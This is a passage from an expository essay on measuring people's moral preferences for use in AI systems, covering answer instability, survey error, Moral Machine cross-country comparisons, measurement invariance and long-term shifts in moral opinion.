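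Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. A single model trained on everyone's answers, based on the older language model GPT-2, had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors in all four groups. Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 15% of the time at random, a program that always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong 15% of the time. A high error rate therefore doesn't prove that the program has learned the wrong weights, and it doesn't measure whether the errors would change who gets a kidney.

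### What random error does to a weight

Suppose that 70% of people really favour patient A, and that 15% of all answers flip to the opposite patient at random, through slips or passing moods. Of every 100 people, 70 favour A, and 59.5 of them on average say so. Another 4.5 of the 30 who favour B say A by mistake. The survey reports 64%. If f is the share of answers that flip, the general formula is:

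observed share = 0.5 + (true share − 0.5) × (1 − 2f)

When f is 0.15, every result moves 30% of the way towards an even split. The log-odds, which determine the weights in a logistic choice model, change less uniformly.

| True share for A | Observed share | True log-odds | Observed log-odds | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 30% |
| 70% | 64% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 | 42% |

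Random errors cancel out in a large survey in the sense that the majority stays on the same side, as it does in every row. Recruiting more people does not remove the shrinkage; it only makes the estimate of the wrong figure, 64%, more precise. Strong preferences also shrink more than weak ones, so random error can change the relative value of two features. In the table, the preference in the bottom row is actually 2.6 times as strong as the one in the middle row, but it appears only 2.2 times as strong in the survey.

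The majority answer is only reliable if both sides make mistakes equally often. One of the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study split the answers 53% to 47%. Suppose 53% of people truly favoured patient A and 47% favoured patient B, but those who favoured A chose B by mistake 20% of the time, while those who favoured B chose A by mistake 10% of the time. A would then receive about 47% of the answers, and B would win even though most people favoured A.

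Some evidence suggests that inconsistent people lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who assumes that inconsistent raters only add random noise could misjudge which requests most people consider harmful.

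### Inattention and difficult choices

Inattention alone doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. All three research teams excluded people or sessions that failed attention checks, and answers still changed. Boerstler and colleagues' second study also had a pop-up that named the chosen patient and offered a chance to go back. Participants changed their answer at that point less than 2% of the time, so few noticed a misclick. Their answers were also about 99% stable on the uncontroversial pairs, which shows that they were generally reading the descriptions.

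Inattention surely explains some changed answers, but response times make it a poor explanation for most of them. On the three controversial pairs, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. When the researchers kept only answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability was 92%, about the same as the 93% for all answers. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly less stability among people who took longer.

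Difficulty fits the data better. Choices were less stable when the two patients were close in a person's own scoring. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54. A logistic choice model with fixed weights would predict this pattern. The amount of information people have to compare mattered less, and difficulty does not seem to depend simply on it, because one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features and still had a stability of 99%.

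People who answer unpredictably get small fitted weights, which make every pair look like a close call for them. Difficulty and instability would then go together partly because of how the researchers calculated difficulty. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Keswani and colleagues, who found the same link between difficulty and instability, describe no such adjustment.

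Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult pairs best show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. A survey that asks only easy questions will get very stable answers, but a model fitted to them will reveal little about how much a child or a life-year counts.

### Opinions formed while answering, or never held

All of these explanations assume that people already have a preference, which the survey measures. The political scientist Philip Converse challenged that assumption in 1964, when he found that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were barely related. He concluded that these people had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work, such as the psychologist Paul Slovic's, suggested, less drastically, that people construct a preference when asked, from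 whatever considerations come to mind. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and base their answer on the few that are prominent at that moment.

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both produce unstable answers, but a designer should leave out only the non-attitudes, because constructed preferences contain some information about what a person values and non-attitudes contain none. Someone who thinks of a patient's children one day and of the patient's long wait the next probably cares about both, and averaging their answers over several days might give a reasonable estimate of how much they care about each.

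Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers should find out which kind of answers they have before deciding how to combine them. To illustrate the problem, they searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, for cases in which one person had given the same reply to the same message scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44. One person had rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another had rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

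The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These numbers can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of them as non-attitudes. The examples are a good reason to distrust ratings of small talk, but they provide little evidence about whether people have opinions on who should get a kidney.

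Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people. They report that two of them (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to requests that differed only in wording. Their stronger evidence comes from the 100 people who rated harmful requests. When two requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Because the wording changed, these differences are framing effects rather than changes of answer to an identical question.

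The kidney studies are more useful for estimating how many people have no opinion. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, someone who guessed at all 20 showings of a pair would average a stability of about 59%. On each controversial pair, only about 15% of participants had a stability below 70%, and between a quarter and two-fifths always chose the same patient. So on any one pair, perhaps one participant in seven answered much like someone without a preference, although someone who found the two patients equally deserving would answer the same way. Most people clearly had a preference, but many did not follow it every time.

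### Telling a change of mind from noise

Some people may have changed their answers for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that a change of mind based on reasons should usually last, so they used their third round to test whether the changes had lasted. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again before the third. The researchers conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

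That conclusion seems too strong. Since 12% of ratings changed sides in the second week, an odds ratio of five implies that roughly a third of the people who had switched sides switched back. If the switches were pure noise, about half would have switched back. Suppose a person says "should" with probability p and "should not" with probability q, independently each time. The chance of switching sides between the first two rounds is 2pq. The chance of switching and then switching back is p²q + q²p, which equals pq because p and q add up to 1. This is half of 2pq, whichever way the person leans.

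If a third of the people who switched later switched back, and we would expect half to do so from noise alone, then about two-thirds of the original switches were noise and about one-third may have lasted. The estimate is rough because the odds ratio comes from a model that also adjusts for differences between participants and between dilemmas, and because a few people moved to the midpoint.

The participants' own accounts give a lower figure. In the third round, 16% said that they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They made about 19% of the switches, and some of those may have had other causes. People are often poor judges of why they changed their minds, so neither estimate is precise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found that people who scored higher on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking were not consistently more likely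 to change their answers. Overall, the evidence suggests that only a minority of the changes people make within a week are reasoned changes of mind.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant had a conversation with a chatbot that tried to change their moral judgments and a control conversation, which can help to show what caused a change. Straight after the persuasive conversation, participants' views on how severely to punish wrongdoers had shifted modestly more than after the control, but two weeks later the overall difference between the two conditions had disappeared. A researcher who had asked only straight after the conversation might have mistaken a temporary change for a lasting one. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also describes a delayed retest. Participants judged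 a set of dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with a language model that had a particular moral leaning, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

The cause of a changed answer determines which answer an AI system should follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should take account of a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness or distraction. They concede that choices alone rarely show which of these happened, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

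When answers change only because of noise, repeating the question is a simple remedy. If 15% of a person's answers flip at random, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to about 6%. But if the person changes their mind after the second answer, the majority will reflect their old opinion.

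## Comparisons between countries

A carmaker that sells the same model in Japan and Mexico has to decide whether to use one set of moral weights in both countries. One set won't work if people in the two countries want opposite things, but it may be acceptable in most cases if they want the same things to different degrees. If the results differ only because the surveys work differently in each country, separate weights would build a measurement error into the car.

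National averages rarely point in opposite directions. They do differ in strength, and some of that difference may come from the surveys.

### The Moral Machine's three clusters

Awad and colleagues used IP addresses to work out where players of the Moral Machine game lived, and calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 players. An algorithm then grouped places with similar AMCEs into three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence).

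| Preference for sparing | Differences between clusters | Country traits that go with a stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| The young | weaker in the East, stronger in the South | individualism |
| High-status people | weaker in the East, stronger in the South | economic inequality |
| More lives | not among the main contrasts | individualism |
| Women | stronger in the South | better health and survival of women relative to men |
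| The fit | stronger in the South | none reported |
| Humans over pets | weaker in the South | none reported |
| People crossing legally | about the same | wealth and the rule of law |
| Pedestrians | about the same | none reported |

Countries differ in how strong these preferences are. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) analysed the game's public data and found that players in all 130 places favoured the larger group, the young and people of high status. Gender comes closest to an exception, since Awad and colleagues report a preference for sparing women in "nearly all" countries.

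The traits in the last column are correlated with the answers across countries, but this doesn't show what causes what. People in unequal countries may favour executives over homeless people because they see inequality every day, or a weak belief in equality may explain both the unequal incomes and the answers. Awad and colleagues also found that countries culturally closer to the United States, according to the World Values Survey, had moral preferences closer to the American ones (a rank correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would not produce this correlation, so it is some evidence that the answers reflect real cultural differences.

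The chart comparing the clusters uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a cluster lies from the average country. It doesn't show the absolute size of the gaps, because a tiny gap can be a whole standard deviation if countries barely differ on a feature. Judging what a gap would mean for a car requires the AMCEs themselves.

### What a score of zero means

The Moral Machine's website has a page where visitors can compare countries, and it also leaves out the original units. It ranks 117 countries and rescales each preference:

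score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

The country with the weakest preference always gets 0 and the country with the strongest always gets 1, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean indifference. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people because its players had the weakest preference for doing so. But Japan's AMCE is 0.374, as Ng and Kasneci point out, so Japanese players still spared the larger group in about 69% of the crashes that tested numbers.

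The same can be done for age. Ng and Kasneci report that the highest AMCE in the ranking was probably 0.585. Guernsey's is higher, at 0.642, but the website seems to have left it out. Including Guernsey would change the scores of the four countries they studied by up to 0.12, which is possible only if the lowest AMCE is about 0.32. The other figures can be derived from that value.

| Country | Score for sparing the young | Approximate AMCE | Age crashes in which players spared the younger group |
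|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |

Mexico's preference looks almost seven times as strong as China's on the website's scale, but the difference in the crash scenarios was about eight percentage points. The scores also depend on which other places are in the ranking. Including Guernsey would lower Mexico's score from 0.68 to 0.56, even with no change in Mexican players' answers.

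The highest and lowest scores may well come from places with very small samples. A place with only 101 players, each judging two age crashes, would have an AMCE with a margin of error of about ±0.12. The whole range from the weakest preference to the strongest is only about 0.27, so some places will rank at the top or bottom by chance.

Ng and Kasneci used these scores as the cultural standard for an audit of four older language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Each model played a robot that had to decide whom to help first, choosing, for example, between five failing students and two, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient in rehabilitation. Ng and Kasneci asked in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish and collected 57,600 decisions. They checked whether the models' preferences were strongest in the countries where the players' preferences had been strongest. On a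 scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order), the average result was 0.09, so the models hardly followed the national differences.

The main test uses only the order of the countries, which the rescaling does not change, so an error counts the same whether the gap between two countries is small or large. On age, a model gets one pair wrong if it puts the United States above Mexico, where the gap is less than one percentage point of choices, and also if it puts China above Mexico, where the gap is about eight. Ng and Kasneci also describe a score of 0.50 as the median country, but it is the midpoint between the two extremes.

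A more serious problem is that the audit uses forced choices as its standard for local preferences. Since players everywhere favoured high-status people when they had to choose, the audit counts a robot that helps the homeless patient first as departing from those preferences. Yet equal treatment was the most common answer on the game's status slider and in Bigman and Gray's surveys. Ng and Kasneci say that their scores describe populations and don't prescribe what a robot should do. But even as a description, a forced choice about a car crash is a doubtful guide to whom people in Mexico would want a hospital robot to help.

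### The same order of cases, at different levels

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases: the familiar switch and footbridge cases, and the loop case. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on the side track. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses, with at least 200 people per country answering all three cases.

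In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case (81% on average), less willing in the loop case (72%) and least willing in the footbridge case (51%). In Many Labs 2, an earlier project covering 19 countries, people in 17 countries were more willing to make the sacrifice in the switch case than in the loop case, though the difference was clear in only 11. The two exceptions had very small samples, so their results could easily be due to chance.

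The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied much more. Americans were far more willing to accept them than Chinese or Japanese participants, but Awad and colleagues warn against treating this difference as the gap between East and West. Acceptance in the United States was among the highest in the West, while acceptance in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the gap. Asian countries also differed a lot from one another.

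Awad and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. People tend to distrust someone who would push a stranger off a bridge, and losing friends is worse where new ones are hard to find. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.56 to 0.67, depending on the case. In Asia the correlations were 0.83 to 0.95, but the published p-values imply that they were based on only six countries. The explanation is plausible, but six countries are too few to rule out many other explanations.

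In a second large project, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues studied why the footbridge case seems worse. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate sacrifices from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Some versions of the dilemma required physical force, such as a push. In some, the victim's death was the means of saving the others, which the researchers call intention, and in others it was a side effect.

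Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, by 0.85 points in the East (d = 0.38), 1.10 in the South (d = 0.51) and 0.59 in the West (d = 0.29). The researchers had also expected force to matter more when the death was intended. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, and counted anything above 10 as strong.

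| Cluster | People in the main analysis | Extra drop when force and intention combine | Bayes factor | Extra drop after adding people who knew such dilemmas | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 323 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 690 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 3 million |
| Western | 2,971 | 1.2 | 150 billion | 1.2 | over 10³⁰ |

The estimated effect of combining force and intention was nearly as large in the South as in the West. The first Bayes factors gave weaker evidence for the South mainly because it had fewer participants, so they do not establish that only Westerners combine force and intention in this way. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 participants per cluster but fell far short in the East and South after excluding 81% of the full sample, mostly people who already knew such dilemmas. With nobody excluded, the evidence was strong in the East as well.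 However, when the story involved a speedboat instead of a trolley, the evidence was strong only in the West. It is not yet known whether the effect holds in the Eastern cluster.

The researchers had also predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries, where people emphasise the group more. Their main results were inconclusive, with Bayes factors close to 1 favouring neither side. They also found no evidence that people in collectivist countries are less accepting of sacrifices overall. These results are compatible with the findings on relational mobility, because people can value the group and still find it easy to make new friends.

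### What can distort a comparison

Both Moral Machine studies relied on volunteers. Of the roughly 20,000 players of the trolley cases who filled in a questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young graduates with an interest in driverless cars probably resemble their compatriots less in a poor country than in a rich one, so the bias may not cancel out when countries are compared. The share who would push someone off the footbridge, 51%, is also high compared with earlier findings, and Awad and colleagues think either a change between generations or the make-up of the sample could explain it. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among a farming population in Nicaragua too, so it isn't limited to internet users.

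Some countries' samples may also contain more careless or confused answers. In Bago and colleagues' project, 19% of Eastern participants found the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones, perhaps because the researchers had taken the stories from an American study. Random errors make preferences look weaker than they are. If 15% of answers flip, a true share of 75% is measured as 67.5%. This drop of 7.5 percentage points is almost exactly the gap between Mexico and China on age, so the gap could arise if Chinese players made that many more random errors than Mexican ones.

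Careless answering probably doesn't explain the whole Eastern pattern, because it would weaken all preferences. Players in the Eastern cluster gave less weight to age and status, but their preference for sparing people who cross legally was about as strong as elsewhere. Carelessness is harder to rule out for a single country such as China, which scores below the United States and Mexico on number, age and status.

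Translation is another risk. The trolley cases appeared in ten languages, and translators turned each version back into the original language to catch changes of meaning. For the car crashes, Awad and colleagues repeated the clustering with only the players who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions. The same clusters appeared, so translation is unlikely to have caused them. Researchers cannot run this check on surveys without pictures. *Life satisfaction around the world*, which deals with a questionnaire about happiness rather than morality, compared language versions within six countries, including Canada, India and China. The versions did not fully meet the standard for comparing averages in any of the six countries, though they came close in three.

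Even with a perfect translation, the size of the cultural gap in a survey depends on whether people are asked what they would do or what they think others would accept. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked the same English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act in trolley cases and how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable. The two groups differed more on the first question than on the second. The Chinese participants were less likely to flip the switch, and their own willingness to act fell further below what they thought others would accept.

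### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal test for some of these problems. It applies to questionnaires in which several questions measure one underlying attitude, and it rests on a simple model of each answer:

answer = a + b × attitude + random error

Here a is the question's starting level and b is how strongly the attitude affects the answer. Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared, and it comes in degrees. Configural invariance requires the same set of questions to measure each attitude in every group. Metric invariance also requires b to be the same, so that a given change in attitude changes the answers by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance requires a to be the same as well. If a differs, two countries with identical attitudes can have different average answers.

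*Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* examines a five-question scale for moral vitalism, the belief that good and evil are real forces in the world. The scale failed the exact tests of metric and scalar invariance, mostly because of one question, which contains the word "natural". As an invented example, suppose people in two countries hold the belief equally strongly, but those in the second find this question easier to agree with and answer it one point higher. Their average over the five questions would then be 0.2 points higher, and a table of national averages would show a difference in belief that doesn't exist. The researchers corrected for this by letting the starting level of that question vary between groups while keeping those of the other questions the same across groups. They could then estimate attitudes on a common scale, on which many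 Asian countries and the United States scored high and Western Europe low.

Sometimes the problem lies in the questionnaire as a whole rather than in a single question. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one of the most widely used moral surveys, sorts people's concerns into five types, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* describes an attempt by Iurino and Saucier to use a short version in 27 countries. In most of them, answers about supposedly different concerns were so closely correlated that the five types could not be separated. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, advises against comparing countries' average scores on this questionnaire, but finds that another questionnaire, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, allows most comparisons.

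These tests compare the questions with one another, so they can miss a response style that raises all the answers by the same amount, such as a habit of agreeing with everything. People may also give the answer they think they ought to give, and the pressure to do so can differ between countries. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* surveyed health workers in California, France and China and found only configural invariance. It lists differences in this pressure among the possible reasons, along with the fact that the Californians answered only online, while some of the others used paper.

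Pairwise comparisons avoid part of the problem because respondents must choose between the options and cannot agree with both or rate both a 7. But the options can still mean different things to different people. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest this is because they see such rules broken more often. Crossing on red may look reckless in Zurich and ordinary in a city where few drivers or pedestrians obey the lights. The smaller weight on crossing legally would then reflect what the act involves there, and might be weak evidence of how much people respect the law.

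### The dispute over philosophical intuitions

Philosophers have also argued about similar evidence, because they often test theories against intuitions, meaning immediate judgments about imagined cases. If these depend on where a person grew up, it is unclear whose intuitions should count as evidence. In 2019 the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* that this worry went beyond the evidence. He wrote that study after study had found the same effects in very different groups.

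Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, called this account "seriously mistaken" and said it was based on a "radically misleading portrait" of the research. They listed many studies that had found differences between groups. Knobe welcomed the list but disagreed with their conclusion. In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he argued that groups can show statistically significant differences and still be strikingly similar, and that the studies Stich and Machery cited showed both difference and similarity.

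Knobe and his critics, Stich and Machery, are partly measuring different things. Knobe asks whether an effect found in one group also appears in another. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (2020), he suggests that people in different groups are often torn between the same two opposing answers. The trolley results fit this well, since people in all 42 countries were more reluctant to push someone than to flip a switch. But the results also fit Stich and Machery's complaint, because the share of people willing to take each action varied considerably between countries.

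A designer needs to know which kind of similarity between countries a program depends on. A psychologist who wants to explain why pushing someone seems worse can work with the order of approval that countries share. A program that must decide whether to sacrifice one person for five needs the level of approval. On the footbridge case, average approval is 51%, which leaves room for national majorities on opposite sides, so a difference in strength between countries can change the decision. For the Moral Machine's preferences on number, age and status, every country's average is on the same side, so differences in strength don't change the decision, at least as long as only one feature is at stake.

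### Disagreement within countries

A national weight is most useful if people within a country mostly agree and countries differ from one another. The age results look more like the reverse. In the website's ranking, the share of age crashes in which players spared the younger group ran from about 66% to 79%. Suppose half of all answers came from countries at the bottom of that range and half from countries at the top, which would make nationality as important as it could be. The overall share would be 72.5%, and the fraction of the variance in answers explained by country would be:

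0.065² / (0.725 × 0.275) = about 2%

The 0.065 is each group's distance from the overall share, and the denominator is the total variance of an answer with two possible values. The other 98% is variation within countries. The calculation somewhat understates the role of nationality, because answers also vary with the other features of each crash and with people's inconsistency. Even if 65% of people in one country and 35% in another were willing to push someone off a bridge, nationality would explain only 9% of the variance in their answers.

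Trolley ratings also varied more between individuals in the same cluster than the average effect of physical force varied between clusters. Dividing the effects of force that Bago and colleagues report by their values of d gives a spread of about two points between individuals within each cluster, while the average effect differed between clusters by only half a point.

Other traits predict people's preferences no better than nationality does. Awad and colleagues had data on the age, gender, education, income, politics and religion of 492,921 players. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences or changed an AMCE by as much as 0.1. The AMCE for sparing the young differs by about 0.15 between China and Mexico, so nationality can matter more than any of these traits, but two people of the same country, sex and religion may still disagree about whom the car should spare.

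A small difference between national averages can still change a program's decision when two features conflict. The preference for the young is roughly 0.7 in China and 1.1 in Mexico on the log-odds scale that logistic weights use. Suppose that one extra life has a weight of 0.9 in both countries, an invented figure, and that a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. The car would spare the child with the Mexican weights and the two elderly people with the Chinese weights. Before giving the car two sets of weights, its designer would need to know that the gap of 0.4 reflects a difference in values, but a difference in how carefully people in the two countries played the game could produce most of it.

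## Change over years and decades

The gap between two countries' moral opinions can grow or reverse while a program that relies on those opinions is still in use. In each country's first round of the World Values Survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent rounds, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Long-running surveys mostly ask questions like this one, or whether divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The answers are a useful guide to how fast moral opinion changes, though they aren't moral weights.

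### Fresh samples and returning participants

Researchers measure long-term change with repeated surveys and panels. A repeated survey puts the same question to a fresh sample each time and shows how opinion changes across a population. A panel questions the same people each time, so it shows which of them changed their minds. If approval of something rises from 40% to 50%, researchers can't tell from a repeated survey whether a tenth of the population changed their minds or approving young adults replaced disapproving old ones. They can tell from a panel, but people drop out of panels, and panels miss new adults unless researchers keep adding them.

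An age effect is a change that comes with growing older. A period effect is a change that reaches everyone at about the same time, such as one caused by a war or a court ruling. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. These effects are hard to separate because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of the three determine the third.

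Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, used three designs to study sacrificial dilemmas. In a single survey, older people were less willing to accept the sacrifice. A panel that judged several dilemmas again after eight years showed no overall change, so ageing alone didn't seem to make people stricter. A newer sample accepted the sacrifice more than an earlier sample of the same age. Hannikainen and colleagues conclude that younger cohorts increasingly accept it.

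The cohort explanation is the simplest, but another fits equally well. Suppose changes in society make everyone half a point more accepting each year, while ageing makes each person half a point less accepting. The panel's average would stay the same, the newer sample would be more accepting, and older people would be stricter at any given time. More data of the same kind could not rule this out; that would require outside evidence on whether ageing has such an effect.

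### Countries moving apart

The World Values Survey asked the same 40 questions about values in every round from 1981 to 2022. Among 406,185 respondents in 76 countries, national averages moved apart on 27 of those questions. The standard deviation of the national averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for children's obedience.

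Much of this change came from rich Western countries, which became more tolerant of personal choices while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes in 2000 and roughly doubled them by 2020. Over that period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

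Far fewer countries took part in the first round than in the last, so countries that joined later may have inflated figures such as the 141%. But the divergence also appears in 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

Newer rounds will show whether the pause has lasted. The eighth round of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People* by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, is expected to finish at the end of 2028. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started in December 2025.

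According to Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), the share of Kenyans who call divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. Someone who designed an AI system using the 2013 figures would have treated the two countries as nearly alike, with Kenya slightly stricter, but by 2025 India was stricter by 35 percentage points.

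Pew also lets respondents answer "not a moral issue", so whether opinion appears to have changed can depend on which answer is counted. Among the 22 countries surveyed in both years, few showed a significant change in the share who think drinking alcohol is wrong, but the share who call it acceptable rose in 13 of the 22. Presumably, many of the people who now call it acceptable had previously said it was not a moral issue.

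### Five years of change and the noise in one survey

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans every May since 2001 whether various behaviours are morally acceptable. The figures below come from its *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, and the last column spreads the total change evenly over the 24 years.

| Behaviour | Acceptable in 2001 | Acceptable in 2025 | Change per five years, in points |
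|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% | 64% | +5.0 |
| Polygamy | 7% | 21% | +2.9 |
| Death penalty | 63% | 56% | −1.5 |
| Married people having an affair | 7% | 8% | +0.2 |
| Cloning humans | 7% | 8% | +0.2 |
| Gambling | 63% | 63% | 0 |

Acceptance of affairs and human cloning barely changed in 25 years. Acceptance of gambling was less steady than it looks, rising to 71% in 2020 and 2022 before falling back. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by about 7.4 percentage points every five years until it peaked at 71% in 2022. That rate is the best estimate here of how quickly a fast-moving item changes.

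That is roughly the size of the sampling error. Gallup (2026) asks roughly 750 people about each behaviour, which gives a margin of error of ±5 points. The difference between two surveys includes the error of both, so its margin is about 5 × √2 = 7 points. Two surveys five years apart would therefore only just detect the fast item's movement. For affairs the margin is smaller, perhaps ±4 points, because nearly everyone gives the same answer, but it is still many times the expected movement of 0.2.

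Changing how a question is presented can shift answers more than several years of real change in opinion. Even the lower estimate of the average framing effect would move support from 50% to 60%, a shift that would take the fast item almost seven years. Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage may show an order effect of similar size. In May 2004, 42% of respondents wanted the law to recognise such marriages when the question followed others about gay rights and relations. Without those earlier questions, 33% did in March and 32% in July. However, these were separate polls, not a randomised experiment, and the gap didn't reappear in 2005. Gallup ran a fairer test of wording in 2006, asking half of its sample about "same-sex couples" and half about "homosexuals". Support was 42% and 39% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

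The latest poll shows how hard it is to tell a turning point from an unrepresentative sample. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours fell by six to nine points between May 2025 and May 2026. Acceptance of birth control dropped from 90% to 83% after more than a decade with little change. About one in 20 comparisons should cross the usual significance threshold by chance, so five significant falls would be too many to attribute to chance if the results were independent. But largely the same people answered all the questions, so a sample that happened to be stricter would lower many results at once.

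These speeds matter more for a fixed normative parameter when they are measured on the log-odds scale of a logistic choice model. The rise from 40% to 71% is a change of 1.30 in 21 years, or 0.31 in five. If opinion about a patient's dependent child moved that fast, the weight per child would shift in five years by the weight of three life-years in the invented kidney example. If it moved as slowly as opinion on affairs, the weight would shift by about 0.03. A single expiry date for all of a system's weights would therefore be too late for some and needlessly early for others.

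Updating the weights every year would not solve the problem, because with surveys of Gallup's size the program would mostly follow sampling error. A survey of the same design would need about 17,000 people each year to detect a yearly change of 1.5 points, the pace of the fast item. Pooling several years' results is cheaper, but the pooled weight then lags behind opinion. Both approaches require the wording to stay the same, which is difficult over decades. Gallup, for example, has changed the wording of its question on gay or lesbian relations, which once referred to "homosexual behavior" and then to "homosexual relations".

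### Whether adults change their minds

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a large American survey, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to introduce two accounts of how such a change comes about:

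active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

If people actively update their views, a new experience becomes part of the starting point for every later answer. If they instead have settled dispositions, its effect wears off, so most lasting change in a population has to come from younger generations replacing older ones.

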